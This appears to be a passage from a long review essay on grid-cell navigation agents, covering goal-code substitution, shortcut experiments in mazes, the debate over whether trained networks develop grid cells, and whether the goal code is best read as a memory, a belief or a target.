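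The researchers also do not report how long the agent kept circling. At the usual rate of about 29 arrivals per episode, the sixth would normally come in the first half, leaving plenty of time for the agent to give up. A rat on a probe trial eventually looks elsewhere. The agent had less reason to learn this, because the goal never moved within an episode during training. The slot also keeps its contents until the next arrival, so the policy network would have kept receiving the substituted goal code for as long as the search failed.

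The published account does not state whether the researchers removed the real goal, so it is unclear what would have happened if the agent had crossed it on its way. Under the normal rules, crossing it would have earned ten points, restarted the agent at a random location and overwritten the substituted goal code with a genuine one. If the agent had passed close to the real goal and turned towards it, that would have been evidence of a second memory, separate from the goal slot.

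The policy network could have held a memory of the old goal, because its recurrent activity had continued through all six arrivals. In the published path, any such memory was too weak to override the new code. The withholding experiment also suggests that the policy network is poor at remembering goals without a goal code, although an agent trained with one might differ. Training adjusted the policy network over 100 steps at a time, so it had little direct pressure to retain information for much longer. Replacing the code after one arrival in some runs and after six or more in others would show whether experience of the real goal makes the agent harder to redirect.

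Repeated trials can strengthen a rat's memory if they are spaced far enough apart. In the experiments that Morris reports, three successful trials ten minutes apart led to a stronger preference six hours later than a single trial did, but three trials 15 seconds apart made no detectable difference. The agent's goal slot holds only the latest pattern, so any cumulative effect of repetition would have to arise in the policy network.

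There is no record of the value estimate during the substitution, although the agent produces one at every step. Banino and colleagues map it only for a larger maze with doors, where the goal code was genuine. Training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a ten-point reward was worth about 9.0 points from ten steps away and 3.7 from 100. If the value estimate was based on the substituted place being the goal, it should have risen noticeably as the agent approached that place. It might then have fallen while the agent circled without receiving a reward. Either result would help show what the edit had changed.

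### Attempts to repeat the work

Banino and colleagues did not release the code for the agents trained by reinforcement learning, because it relied on proprietary components. They said their description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the agents. Two of the multi-room mazes are publicly available, but the square arena was a custom environment that another team would have to recreate from the description.

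They did release the code for training the grid network by supervised learning, and most of the follow-up work concerns that part. *Released Code* (2020) announces an independent version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Attempts to rebuild the network have had mixed results. Zeeuwe (2019), in *On the Emergence of Biologically-Plausible Representation in Recurrent Neural Networks for Navigation*, trained a simplified version and found that most of its units responded to heading and none were typical grid-like units. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, obtained grid-like units in networks trained to path integrate, but only with suitable training settings. These studies help show how reliably a grid-like code emerges, but they did not test whether replacing a stored code redirects an agent.

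No independent group appears to have published a replication of either the substitution or the withholding experiment. The agents that Liu and Borisyuk trained had recurrent memory but no separate goal code to replace. *EDEN* (2025), a more recent system, trains navigation policies on grid-cell activity and reports success rates and step counts. Its evaluation tests how well the policies learn and whether camera and motion data can be converted into grid-cell activity, but not how the agent responds when an experimenter changes its goal.

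## Did changing the goal code produce the shortcuts?

Changing the goal code did not produce the shortcuts. Banino and colleagues replaced the goal code in the square arena, which had no corridors or doors. They studied shortcuts in two other mazes, where they opened doors but did not change the goal code, so the agent steered by the pattern it had saved at the real goal. The results also come from three separately trained agents with the same design. One learned in the arena, another in multi-room mazes with doors, and the third in the second shortcut maze.

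The goal code changed once in each shortcut test, as it ordinarily does, when the agent first reached the goal and its arrival filled the goal slot. The doors opened at the same time, so the agent began its next trip with both a genuine goal code and newly opened doors.

### Tolman's test with rats

Both mazes follow a tradition that Edward Tolman began. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained rats to cross a round table, run through an alley and follow a path with three right-angled turns to food. After each rat had made five complete runs, the researchers blocked the alley and added 18 straight paths fanning out from the table, an arrangement now called the sunburst maze. Path 6 ended about ten centimetres from where the entrance to the food box had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took it. If the rats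 had spread evenly over the 12 full-length paths, about 8% would have taken each one.

Tolman and colleagues used this behaviour to define expectation. By their definition, a hungry rat expects food at a place if, on finding its trained path blocked, it takes the path that points straight there. The definition does not specify what inside the rat produces the choice. The only lamp in the room stood just behind the food, so a rat that ran towards the light could have met this definition. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light looked much the same from the paths on either side of path 6, yet only five rats chose those paths.

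Later experiments have rarely reproduced the result. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) compared 47 experiments from 13 studies, including the original. Subjects preferred the shortcut at above-chance levels in only 17% of the experiments, preferred a path next to the old one in 32%, and had no clear preference in 26%. Rats generally did not follow the lamp when experimenters moved it, but people in virtual versions of the maze often did. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) found that people with no distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the most direct corridor. But according to Duvelle and Grieves, the groups in that study that did not favour the shortcut could point to the goal as accurately as the group that did, so failing to take a shortcut is weak evidence that someone does not know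 where the goal is.

### The sunburst maze with doors

Banino and colleagues built a version of the sunburst maze with five parallel corridors instead of radiating paths. Each corridor had a door at the end nearest the agent's starting point, and the goal was always in the same spot on the far side. At first only door 5 was open, which forced the agent to take a roundabout route. After the agent first reached the goal, all five doors opened and stayed open for the rest of the episode. After each arrival, the agent returned to the same starting point, facing the same way.

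The agents had trained in a multi-room maze called "goal-doors", and the researchers froze their weights before the test. Over 100 episodes, the grid cell agent averaged 124.1 points per episode, or about 12 arrivals at the goal. The place cell agent averaged 60.9 points and the baseline 59.7. The grid cell agent favoured the doors that gave the most direct routes to the goal, while the other two did not reliably use the shortcuts.

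The choice of door is better evidence than the score, which also depends on how quickly an agent first finds the goal and how well it gets around walls. The grid cell agent was already far ahead in goal-doors, where it averaged 284.3 points against 90.5 for the place cell agent and 48.7 for the baseline, so some of its lead in the sunburst maze could reflect general skill. It is unclear whether the published door counts cover only the first trip after the doors opened or include later trips, when an agent using the same door again was repeating a route.

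Door 5 stayed open, whereas Tolman's rats found their old path blocked. The agent could have kept to its original route, so its choice of another shows a preference. But it had reached the goal through door 5 only once in that episode, so it had little habit to overcome.

### The double E-maze

The second maze gave the agents a much stronger habit. A central room had three corridors on each side, and the goal was placed at random at the bottom left or bottom right in each episode. The corridor with the shortest route on each side stayed closed at both ends throughout a billion steps of training, so the agents could not enter it or see inside. Of the other two corridors on each side, one was open at a time, chosen at random after each arrival.

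During testing, Banino and colleagues froze the weights and opened every corridor after the agent's first arrival. The grid cell agent then used the short corridor, while the comparison agents kept to the longer routes they had learned. The table gives the differences in score as effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals. An effect size is the gap between two averages relative to how much the scores typically vary.

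| Comparison | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cell agent and place cell agent | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.29) | 1.89 (1.69 to 2.09) |
| Grid cell agent and baseline | 2.99 (2.69 to 3.29) | 12.77 (11.48 to 14.07) |
| Place cell agent and baseline | 2.92 (2.63 to 3.21) | 14.87 (13.35 to 16.38) |

The grid cell agent and the place cell agent performed almost equally well in training, so a difference in general skill explains little of the gap between them at test. This makes the double E-maze the more convincing of the two experiments. The place cell agent had a larger effect size against the baseline, but that does not mean it outscored the grid cell agent. Effect sizes are larger when scores vary less, and the place cell agent's scores may have been more uniform.

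The place cell agent had an exact code for the goal's position but did not use it to take a shortcut. It resembled the people who could point to the goal but did not choose the direct corridor.

### What a shortcut adds to the substitution

Vector navigation should work even across ground the agent has never visited, but the substitution experiment did not test this. The arena was open floor, and the substituted goal code came from a point the agent had already visited, so the agent may have crossed the same ground before. In the double E-maze, no agent had been inside the short corridor before the test, so the grid cell agent's first trip through it cannot have been a replay of a learned route.

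The goal code that the agent saved after arriving by a long corridor also worked when it returned by the short one, so the code cannot have specified a fixed series of turns. The code also could not record that a door had opened after the agent saved it, so the policy network had to get that information from elsewhere, most obviously from its image features. The substitution showed that a new code can change the agent's destination, and the shortcuts show that the agent can also take a new route to the same destination. Both results are consistent with the goal code indicating where to go and the policy network finding a way there.

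The researchers never replaced or withheld the goal code in these mazes, so the shortcuts alone do not show that it guided the agent. Banino told Quanta Magazine that the work gave a proof of principle that "grid cells are used for taking shortcuts". The maze evidence for this is a comparison between agents with different inputs, which shows that the grid cell agent's design helps, but not which part of its activity sends it through a particular door.

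The agent's position estimate may also have been poor inside the short corridor, because the grid network had no training data from there and had to continue path integration into unfamiliar space. But a corridor has only two ends, so the agent could have got through by following the walls. Its decision to enter is therefore more informative than its success in getting through.

### Could training with doors explain the shortcuts?

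In goal-doors, the doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. A trained grid cell agent reached the goal 28 times per 90-second episode, so it met about 28 new door arrangements. It was therefore used to doors opening before it was tested in the sunburst maze, although the maze's layout was unfamiliar. All three agents had trained with these doors, so this experience was not enough to produce reliable shortcuts, but the grid cell agent may have learned more from it.

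Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such experience matters. Their agents saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight and had to reach an invisible target that was always in the same corner. They had no ready-made position code or goal slot. A pink wall blocked a shortcut to the target but was absent with a fixed probability in each training episode. By the end of training, agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes took it about half the time when it was available, while those trained with it open in at least 30% of episodes took it almost every time.

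An agent can therefore learn to take shortcuts without a supplied grid code or a saved goal code, and fairly small differences in training can have a large effect. Knowing its position is not enough for an agent to take shortcuts either, since in the agents that Liu and Borisyuk trained, the coding of position settled early while shortcut use kept improving long afterwards. These findings weaken the sunburst result as evidence for vector navigation, because the agent had practised so much with new openings when it was trained with doors.

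It does less to explain the double E-maze. The agents in the 2024 study could practise the shortcut on which they were later tested, whereas the short corridors in the double E-maze never opened during training. The closest comparison would be an agent that had never met an open shortcut, but the lowest rate of exposure that Liu and Borisyuk report is 10%. The agents in the double E-maze did learn that the available corridor could change, which may have made them more likely to try a new one.

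Liu and Borisyuk also found that the agents' recurrent activity differed depending on whether they were heading for the shortcut or the longer route, even when they were in similar positions. The difference grew with training when the researchers fed every agent the same recorded actions, so changes in behaviour cannot fully explain the increase. If the grid cell agent's policy network works similarly, its activity could reflect the choice of route while the goal code holds only the destination.

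### Visible openings and a habit of heading for the goal

The agent's starting point, its heading and the goal's position were the same in every sunburst episode, so a simple rule, such as going through the nearest open door or keeping to one side, could have favoured the same doors each time. The goal was also a visible red object in goal-doors, and Banino and colleagues do not state whether the agent could see it through an open corridor in the shortcut mazes. If it could, the sight of the goal might have attracted the agent, as the lamp might have attracted Tolman's rats.

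All the agents received images of the maze, so visible openings alone cannot explain why only the grid cell agent took the shortcuts. A habit of always turning the same way cannot explain them in the double E-maze either, because the agent restarted in the middle facing north, and the goal was on the left in some episodes and on the right in others.

A general habit of heading for the goal is harder to distinguish from vector navigation, because vector navigation would produce that habit. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* describes a model that heads for the goal using grid cells, avoids nearby obstacles and sets a closer subgoal if it gets stuck. An agent that could only head for the goal and avoid obstacles could still enter a newly opened corridor because it lay in roughly the right direction, without working out that it led to the goal. The double E-maze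 result is therefore better evidence that the agent used the goal's direction than that it understood the maze's layout.

### The missing combined experiment

Nobody appears to have tried substituting the goal code after opening a new corridor in a maze. Blind agents have taken shortcuts after receiving another blind agent's memory, but those agents had a different design. The double E-maze would suit the experiment well because each of its two possible goal sites has its own short corridor.

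After the agent reaches a goal on the left, the researchers could replace its goal code with one saved at the right-hand site in an earlier episode. The saved code should still be valid because the coordinates stay constant. They could test each goal code with the short corridors open and with them sealed. If the code sets the destination and sealing the corridors affects only the route, the four combinations should produce four different paths, leading left or right through a long or short corridor. The goal would have to be invisible, and only the first trip after the change should count.

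If the agent went right through the short corridor, the edited goal code would have sent it along a path it had never taken, and the edit could fairly be said to have produced a shortcut. If it went right by a longer corridor, even though it took the short one on the left with a genuine code, the edit would have changed its destination without carrying over its ability to take a shortcut. That ability might then depend on having recently found the goal on that side.

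The agent might instead take the short corridor on the left, back to the real goal. That would mean it was relying on a memory outside the goal slot, and the shortcuts in the original experiment might not have depended on the slot at all. Wandering around the central room would be the hardest result to interpret. The researchers would also need to test an earlier code for the same goal, to rule out that the swap itself had confused the agent.

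## Does the result depend on grid-like units?

The substitution experiment showed that a stored location code can steer the agent. It could not show whether the code has to be grid-like, because Banino and colleagues replaced all 256 units of the goal code at once, and only about a fifth of those units were grid-like. To investigate that question, they silenced parts of the goal code and built agents that stored place-cell activity instead.

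### Silencing parts of the goal code

Banino and colleagues gave each unit a grid score, which measures how regularly its patches of activity are arranged. A hexagonal lattice matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30. The score is therefore the lowest correlation between the pattern and its rotated copy at 60 and 120 degrees, minus the highest at 30, 90 and 150. They counted units scoring above 0.37 as grid-like.

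The researchers then set 64 units, a quarter of the goal code, to zero and ran the agent for 100 episodes in the square arena. They did this with the most grid-like units, with random units, and with patchy units that fell short of the threshold. Like the grid-like units, the patchy units had 3 to 13 separate patches of activity. They responded only weakly to heading.

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score | Correlation between decoded and true distance |
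|---|---|---|
| 64 most grid-like | 126.1 | 0.38 |
| 64 random | 152.5 | 0.45 |
| 64 patchy but not grid-like | 151.7 | Not reported |

Silencing the most grid-like units reduced the agent's arrivals per episode by about 2.6 more than silencing other units did. It also made the distance to the goal slightly harder to decode from the policy network. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in decoding is 0.03 to 0.13.

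The effect size is 0.38 for both comparisons of scores, so the scores overlapped a great deal. If they were roughly normally distributed, an episode with random units silenced would score higher than one with the most grid-like units silenced only about 61% of the time. The published confidence interval for the effect size, 0.34 to 0.42, looks too narrow. With 100 episodes per condition, the formula in the paper's supplement gives roughly 0.10 to 0.66, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

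### An agent trained to cope with missing units

These scores come from the special agent, which was trained with random parts of its goal code missing so that a partly blank code would not disrupt it just by being unfamiliar. This training can also make the agent spread its reliance over many units, so silencing a group of them should impair it less. Banino and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason the effect was fairly mild. The lesions may therefore understate how much the ordinary agent, which was used for the substitution, relied on its grid-like units.

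The lesions also differed in how closely they resembled training, since a random selection would almost never remove all the grid-like units together. If 21.4% of this agent's units were grid-like, as in the network described earlier, there were about 55 of them, and silencing the 64 most grid-like units removed them all. Silencing 64 patchy units left another 110 patchy units in place. Some of the difference in score could therefore come from losing a whole type of unit, whatever its pattern. The random lesion adds little as a control because about two thirds of all the units were patchy, so most of the units it silenced would have been patchy too.

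Banino and colleagues do not report how this agent scored with a complete goal code. The ordinary agent's score of 289 cannot be used as that baseline, because the two agents were trained differently. It is therefore unclear how much silencing 64 units, regardless of type, lowered the score.

The agent trained without a goal code averaged 123.2, which provides a rough baseline. An agent trained with a goal code scored about 29 points higher than this when random units in the code were silenced, but only 3 points higher when the most grid-like units were silenced. By this measure, silencing the grid-like units did severe damage. But the two agents were trained separately, and a damaged goal code could mislead an agent that had learned to rely on it. Its score could then fall this low even if the remaining units still held useful information.

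### Place cells as a goal code

The place cell agents also stored a code for the goal. For the main place cell agent, Banino and colleagues tried three sizes of place field and kept the smallest, with a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres, because it gave the best score.

They also built two agents to check whether the number and size of the fields explained the grid cell agent's advantage. They counted 660 separate patches in the maps of the grid-like units, and the patch sizes clustered around 8.2, 15.0 and 21.7 centimetres. One agent received 660 place cells with these sizes in matching proportions, and the other received 256, the same as the number of units in the grid network's linear layer.

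In the open arena, the grid cell agent averaged 289 points, the agent with uniform fields 238, the agent with 256 mixed fields 225, and the agent with 660 mixed fields 212. All of them did far better than the baseline, which averaged 112. Knowing their own position is unlikely to explain the place cell agents' lead over the baseline, because it helped the grid cell agent so little when that agent had no goal code. The place cell agents almost certainly used their stored codes to return to the goal, so a stored code can be useful without being grid-like.

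Banino and colleagues report no substitution test on these agents. If the agents' stored codes work as the goal code does, replacing one with the code for another place should send the agent to that place. This seems likely, but nobody appears to have tested it.

The policy network of the agent with uniform fields may have learned which way to go for many pairs of places, which would help little outside the practised area. The agent probably did not navigate by moving in whichever direction made its current code more like the stored one, because its place fields were too small for that to work across the arena.

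Scores in larger spaces fit this explanation. In one of the standard multi-room mazes, the grid cell agent averaged 346.5 points, the place cell agent 258.8 and the baseline, which has no location code, 137.0. When the researchers tested trained agents in a longer maze, measuring 2.7 by 4.25 metres, the grid cell agent averaged 366.5 points, while the place cell agent averaged 175.7, less than the baseline's 219.4.

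Another comparison helps separate the form of the code from its accuracy. The "place cell prediction agent" received the grid network's estimates of place-cell and head-direction activity, for both its current position and the goal. The network computes these estimates from its linear layer, so they cannot contain information about position that the layer lacks. This agent did substantially worse than the grid cell agent, which received the layer itself.

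The form of the code therefore matters, but the linear layer differs from a place code in other ways besides its grid-like units. It also has many patchy units and some that respond to heading or borders. To isolate the effect of the grid-like units, the researchers would have to train one agent on those units alone and another on an equal number of patchy units.

### Do the networks really develop grid cells?

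These comparisons assume that some of the units are grid-like. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported training the same type of network to path integrate using the same narrow place-cell targets and obtaining irregular patches that repeated only roughly.

Their explanation starts from what the network has to output. Let each row of a matrix P hold the correct place-cell activity at one location, and each row of G the activity of the hidden units there. The network multiplies G by a matrix of weights, W, and training tries to make the result match P. A simple version of this task is to minimise

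‖P − GW‖²

which is the total squared error over all locations and place cells.

If identical place fields cover the floor evenly, the best hidden patterns are combinations of waves, each forming parallel stripes across the floor. The shape of the place fields determines which wavelengths are most useful:

- Broad, bell-shaped fields, known as Gaussian fields, favour the longest waves that fit in the room. In a square room these run parallel to the walls, and two crossed sets of stripes make a square lattice.
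- Fields surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity favour a shorter wavelength, with stripes in any direction. An arbitrary mixture of these looks like irregular blobs.
- If the hidden units' activity also cannot fall below zero, the best mixture has three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

The linear units in the grid cell agent can have negative activity, so this theory gives no reason to expect hexagonal patterns from them. Some could still look hexagonal by accident, because a square room allows only certain waves and a few of these combine into a pattern that looks hexagonal. Sorscher and colleagues also found that the shape of the room can make lattice spacings cluster as though they belonged to modules. The clustered spacings that Banino and colleagues found may therefore be weaker evidence for modules than they seem.

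In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete made a broader criticism. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate, varying the architecture, the training settings and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

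Networks that had to output coordinates or Gaussian place fields did not develop lattices. Lattices appeared only when the target fields had a ring of suppression, and only within a narrow range of settings. The width of the target fields determined the spacing of the lattice, and individual networks almost always produced one spacing rather than several modules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets varied sizes and several fields each, as real place cells have, the networks located themselves just as well but the lattices disappeared. They concluded that researchers had built the grids into the targets, and that path integration alone does not produce them.

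### The reply and the noise problem

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already accounted for these failures, according to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). They also released code in which Gaussian targets did produce lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used an architecture like the one from 2018, including its heavy dropout, and that its lattices were square. Reducing the dropout, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimizer made the lattices disappear without harming path integration.

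Both groups consider the shape of the targets important but describe its role differently. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues still maintain that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if the networks' activity cannot be negative. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argue that biological grid cells probably arise in some other way.

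The most damaging criticism of the goal code concerns the grid score. Smoothing a map of random numbers leaves blobs of similar size, and some of these maps will look hexagonal by chance. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, earlier work by Sorscher's group showed that the hexagonal patterns from 2018 were indistinguishable from such smoothed noise. Banino and colleagues had set their grid-score threshold by moving each unit's patches to random positions, and checked it against 500 untrained networks. Neither test rules out that a trained network produces smooth but otherwise irregular maps.

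The critics retrained the path-integrating network on its own. The grid network in the navigating agent also received visual input and was trained with different settings. Its units could be more or less grid-like than those in the retrained networks, so the criticism applies to the agent only by analogy.

### Where the dispute stands

In their January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington do not consider sensitivity to training settings a decisive objection, since the brain might use the settings that work. They are more concerned that the successful targets have a ring of suppression, which recordings from place cells do not show. They call the units from 2018 "somewhat griddy" and repeat the concern about smoothed noise.

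They are still optimistic about the general idea. They think networks robustly learn grid cells if they have to path integrate and encode position with low, non-negative activity, although the exact requirements remain unclear. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022) support this with a mathematical argument in *Actionable Neural Representations*. They require that a given movement, such as a step north, change the code by the same rule everywhere. If the code must also distinguish positions well with limited, non-negative activity, the best solution they find consists of several modules of hexagonal grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington both worked on this theory, so their review is not neutral about it.

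Dorrell and Whittington also compare grid cells with other codes. If there are enough neurons to cover the space, place cells are the best code. If neurons are scarce and the code does not have to support path integration, cells with several randomly placed fields can do better than grid cells. A lattice is useful because it makes the code easy to update as the animal moves.

This reasoning applies to the current code but not directly to the goal code, which stays fixed until the next arrival. The goal code only has to identify a place in a form that the policy network can compare with the current code, so it might not have to be grid-like even if path integration required a lattice.

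Some results cast doubt on whether path integration in trained networks depends on grid-like units. Dorrell and Whittington describe virtual agents studied by Schøyen and colleagues, in which units with band-like patterns appeared to do the path integration. The networks could still path integrate without their grid cells. A later analysis suggests this is because the networks use the band-like units to track movement separately along two directions, then build grid patterns from the results. The brain appears to use a different mechanism.

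In the grid cell agent, the linear layer containing the grid-like units does not feed back into the recurrent units, so it only passes on an estimate of position that the recurrent units have already computed. The grid-like units could therefore help with steering only by making that estimate easier for the policy network to use.

Li and colleagues report grid-like patterns in feedforward networks (which have no recurrent memory) trained on non-spatial tasks. They interpret this as evidence that a grid code is an effective representation. It also means that finding a grid-like unit in a network is not enough to show that the network uses it to navigate.

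### Grid codes in a newer navigation agent

*EDEN* calculates its grid code from a formula, so the question of whether grid cells emerge does not arise. The code has 72 units with different spacings, shifts and orientations. A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives their activity along with the agent's heading and speed. For comparison, *EDEN* also trains similar policies on raw coordinates, on camera images, and on the output of a program that detects the goal object in the image.

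In an open room, nearly all the agents learned quickly. The harder task had a wall between the agent and the goal. The agent with raw coordinates never reached the goal in the simpler of two simulators, while the agent with the grid code succeeded in more than 94% of episodes. Both codes came from the agent's true position, so the difference must lie in how easily the policy could learn from them. The agent with the grid code also outperformed the agents with images and object detection in that simulator. In the more realistic simulator, where every agent also had distance readings from a laser scanner, the agent with object detection learned fastest and most steadily, but the agent with the grid code reached a similar success rate after a million training steps.

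A grid code can therefore help a navigation agent learn, but it is not always the best input. *EDEN* does not compare grid cells with place cells or irregular patches, so the benefit could come from having many overlapping patterns of different sizes rather than from hexagons. The goal was also in the same place in every episode, so the agent did not need to store a goal code. Its success therefore provides no evidence about whether such a code should be grid-like.

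### If the sceptics are right

The substitution result would hold even if the units that Banino and colleagues called grid-like were irregular patches that happened to score well. To send the agent somewhere, the goal code has to differ from place to place in a way that the policy network has learned to use. A few hundred smooth, irregular maps can provide this, because each place has its own combination of activity and nearby places have similar combinations. The agent's large gain from having a goal code would also be unaffected.

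The measured effect of the lesion would be unchanged, but it would need another explanation. For example, the 64 units with the highest grid scores might matter more because their activity varies more strongly from place to place. Silencing them would then remove more information about the goal, regardless of how their patches were arranged. The published controls match the number of patches but not the amount of information about location.

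The account of steering by phases would be harder to defend if the units had irregular patches instead of grids. Subtracting one grid pattern from another within a module requires units with the same spacing whose patterns are shifted copies of one another. Irregular patches do not form such modules, so the policy network would have to have learned another way to compute a direction from two codes. The agent would still show that an artificial network can steer by a stored location code, but it would offer little support for the theory that animals do so with grid cells.

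A modified substitution could test how much the grid-like units matter. The experimenters could build a goal code by taking the values of the grid-like units from one place and the values of all the other units from a second place, then see where an ordinary agent goes. If it went to the first place, even though only about 55 units encoded it and the other 200 encoded the second, the grid-like units would have a special role in steering. Such a mixture never occurs naturally, so the experimenters would also need to try mixtures in which 55 patchy or randomly chosen units came from one place and the rest from the other.

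## Did the edit change a remembered place, a belief or a target?

When the researchers put a place's pattern in the goal slot, the agent went to that place, whether or not the pattern was grid-like. The edit might have given the agent a false memory of where it had found the goal, changed its belief about where the goal was, or simply given it a different place to go. The published experiment fits all three possibilities, largely because the remembered place, the believed goal location and the target never differed during training.

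### Three readings of the goal code

The goal code can be read as a memory because the program saves it when the agent arrives at the goal, which makes it a trace of a past event. Banino and colleagues also describe vector navigation as comparing current activity with that of "a remembered goal". On this reading, the substitution gave the agent an unusual false memory. The agent had visited the substituted place, and its grid network had produced that pattern there. The only false part was that the agent had found the goal there, and that came from putting the pattern in the goal slot. The same 256 numbers represent the agent's own position when the policy network receives them as the current code, and the goal's position when it receives them through the goal slot.

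The agent's training gives a reason to read the code as a belief about where the goal is now. Returning to the goal's earlier location earns points only if the goal is still there, and it always was in the episodes where the policy network learned to follow the code. If the researchers moved the goal without changing the code, the code would still be accurate as a memory but would be false as a belief.

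The best argument for the target reading is that the code's only known use is to direct movement. The agent goes to the goal, but it does not report where the goal is or make plans that involve staying away from it. When it reached the substituted place and found nothing, it circled. This fits an agent that has no reason to leave because the place itself is its target. An agent that wanted the reward and was wrong about where to find it should eventually look elsewhere.

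The circling is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Banino and colleagues list no action for standing still, so an agent trying to stay at a point might have to loop around it. The agent could also be searching for the goal. The grid network's position estimates are typically off by several centimetres, so during training the agent may often have reached the coded place, missed the unmarked goal and had to look nearby. Tight loops would then be a sensible response to a belief that the goal is close. Loops that widened over time would suggest a search, and loops of constant size would suggest steering towards a fixed point, but the researchers report no measurements of the loops.

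In training, the next reward was in the place where the agent had last found the goal, so that was also the place to head for. A policy network would have earned the same score whether it used the code as a record of where the goal had been, a belief about where the reward was or an instruction about where to go, so reinforcement learning did not favour any of these uses.

The agent's tendency to approach whatever place the goal code specifies also stayed the same after the substitution, because it lies in the policy network's weights, which the researchers had frozen. If the agent's "goal" is this general tendency, the edit did not change it. The target reading claims only that the edit changed the particular place the agent was trying to reach.

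### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should fit the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world fits them. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man buys, the mistake is in the list, but if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in his shopping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces the distinction to Anscombe and to later work by John Searle and others.

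The goal code has both directions of fit. It works like a desire when the agent is not at the coded place, because the agent moves and the code stays the same. It also works like a belief, because if it does not match the goal's actual location, the agent's next arrival at the goal overwrites it. After the substitution, only reaching the real goal could have corrected the code, but the code was leading the agent away from that goal.

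A fixed rule in the program, not the policy network, makes this correction, so the agent corrects its own belief only if the rule counts as part of the agent. If only the policy network counts as the agent, the goal code is closer to an instruction from outside.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue against using direction of fit to distinguish beliefs from desires. In the popular version they discuss, beliefs aim to fit the world and desires aim to make the world fit them. A stored pattern does not literally aim at anything, so for the grid-cell agent we have to ask what changes in response to what. Even then, it can be unclear whether the goal code is more like a belief or a desire. It looks like a desire because it stays the same however long the agent circles without reward, but people also hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence.

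### Representations that describe and direct at once

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) argues that some simple representations have both directions of fit, describing the world and directing behaviour at the same time. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One example is a hen's food call. It directs the chicks to come to the hen, and it also describes food as present, because the call only does them any good if there is food. The chicks move in direct response to the call, without needing to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do.

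Millikan bases the distinction on function, by which she means, roughly, the past effects that explain why things of a certain type still exist. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if what it represents has to be true for its users to succeed in the normal way when it guides them.

By these definitions the goal code is both directive and descriptive. Training strengthened the policy network's response to the code because following it took the agent to the coded place, where the goal was, and this earned points. The directive content is roughly "go to this place", and the descriptive content is "the goal is at this place". After the substitution, the agent followed the directive even though the description was false.

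Millikan's discussion of honeybees is even closer to the agent's case. A bee that has found nectar dances to indicate where the nectar is, and there is evidence that the other bees then mark the location on an inner map. Millikan argues that if a bee uses this mark only to fly to the nectar and collect it, the mark itself both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it. The condition matters because a bee that could also use the mark for other purposes could combine the same location with different aims, as people do with beliefs. Nobody has shown that the grid cell agent uses its goal code for anything other than returning to the goal. The code may also affect the value estimate, but the estimate does not steer the trained agent.

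Millikan notes that a bee will not respond to a dance that indicates nectar at a spot where the bee has previously found a large body of water. This suggests that the bee can check the indicated location against what it already knows. The substitution experiment involved a similar conflict, since the researchers took the code from a point the agent had visited without finding the goal there. In principle, the agent had evidence that going to that point would bring no reward, but it went anyway. This counts slightly against the idea that the policy network weighs the code against other information, as it might with a belief. But the agent may have passed through the point long before the edit, and its training gave it little reason to remember places where it had found nothing.

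Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, raises a more general problem for Millikan's approach, which is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a representation is about by its function. Artiga argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations do. Saying that the goal code does both would then not distinguish it from an ordinary belief or desire. It would be more informative to ask how far the agent can use the description without following the directive.

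Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation. The heart's contractions cause the blood to distribute oxygen, but it would be odd to say they represent a command to distribute it. Ward proposes that a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead to grasping with different combinations of fingers. The state must also make a specific contribution, meaning roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome.

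The goal code clearly meets the requirement of different behaviours, because the agent returns to the same place from random starting points, using different movements each time. The evidence for a specific contribution is weaker. In ordinary episodes, different codes went with different destinations, but the goal was at each of those destinations, so something other than the code might have helped the agent find them. The substitution is one case where the code changed and the goal did not. The researchers could strengthen the evidence by substituting codes from points 20 centimetres apart, trying each from several starting positions, and checking whether the agent's destination moves in steps of the same size. A positive result would support the target reading but would not rule out the belief reading, because Ward accepts that a state can both direct behaviour and carry information about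 the world.

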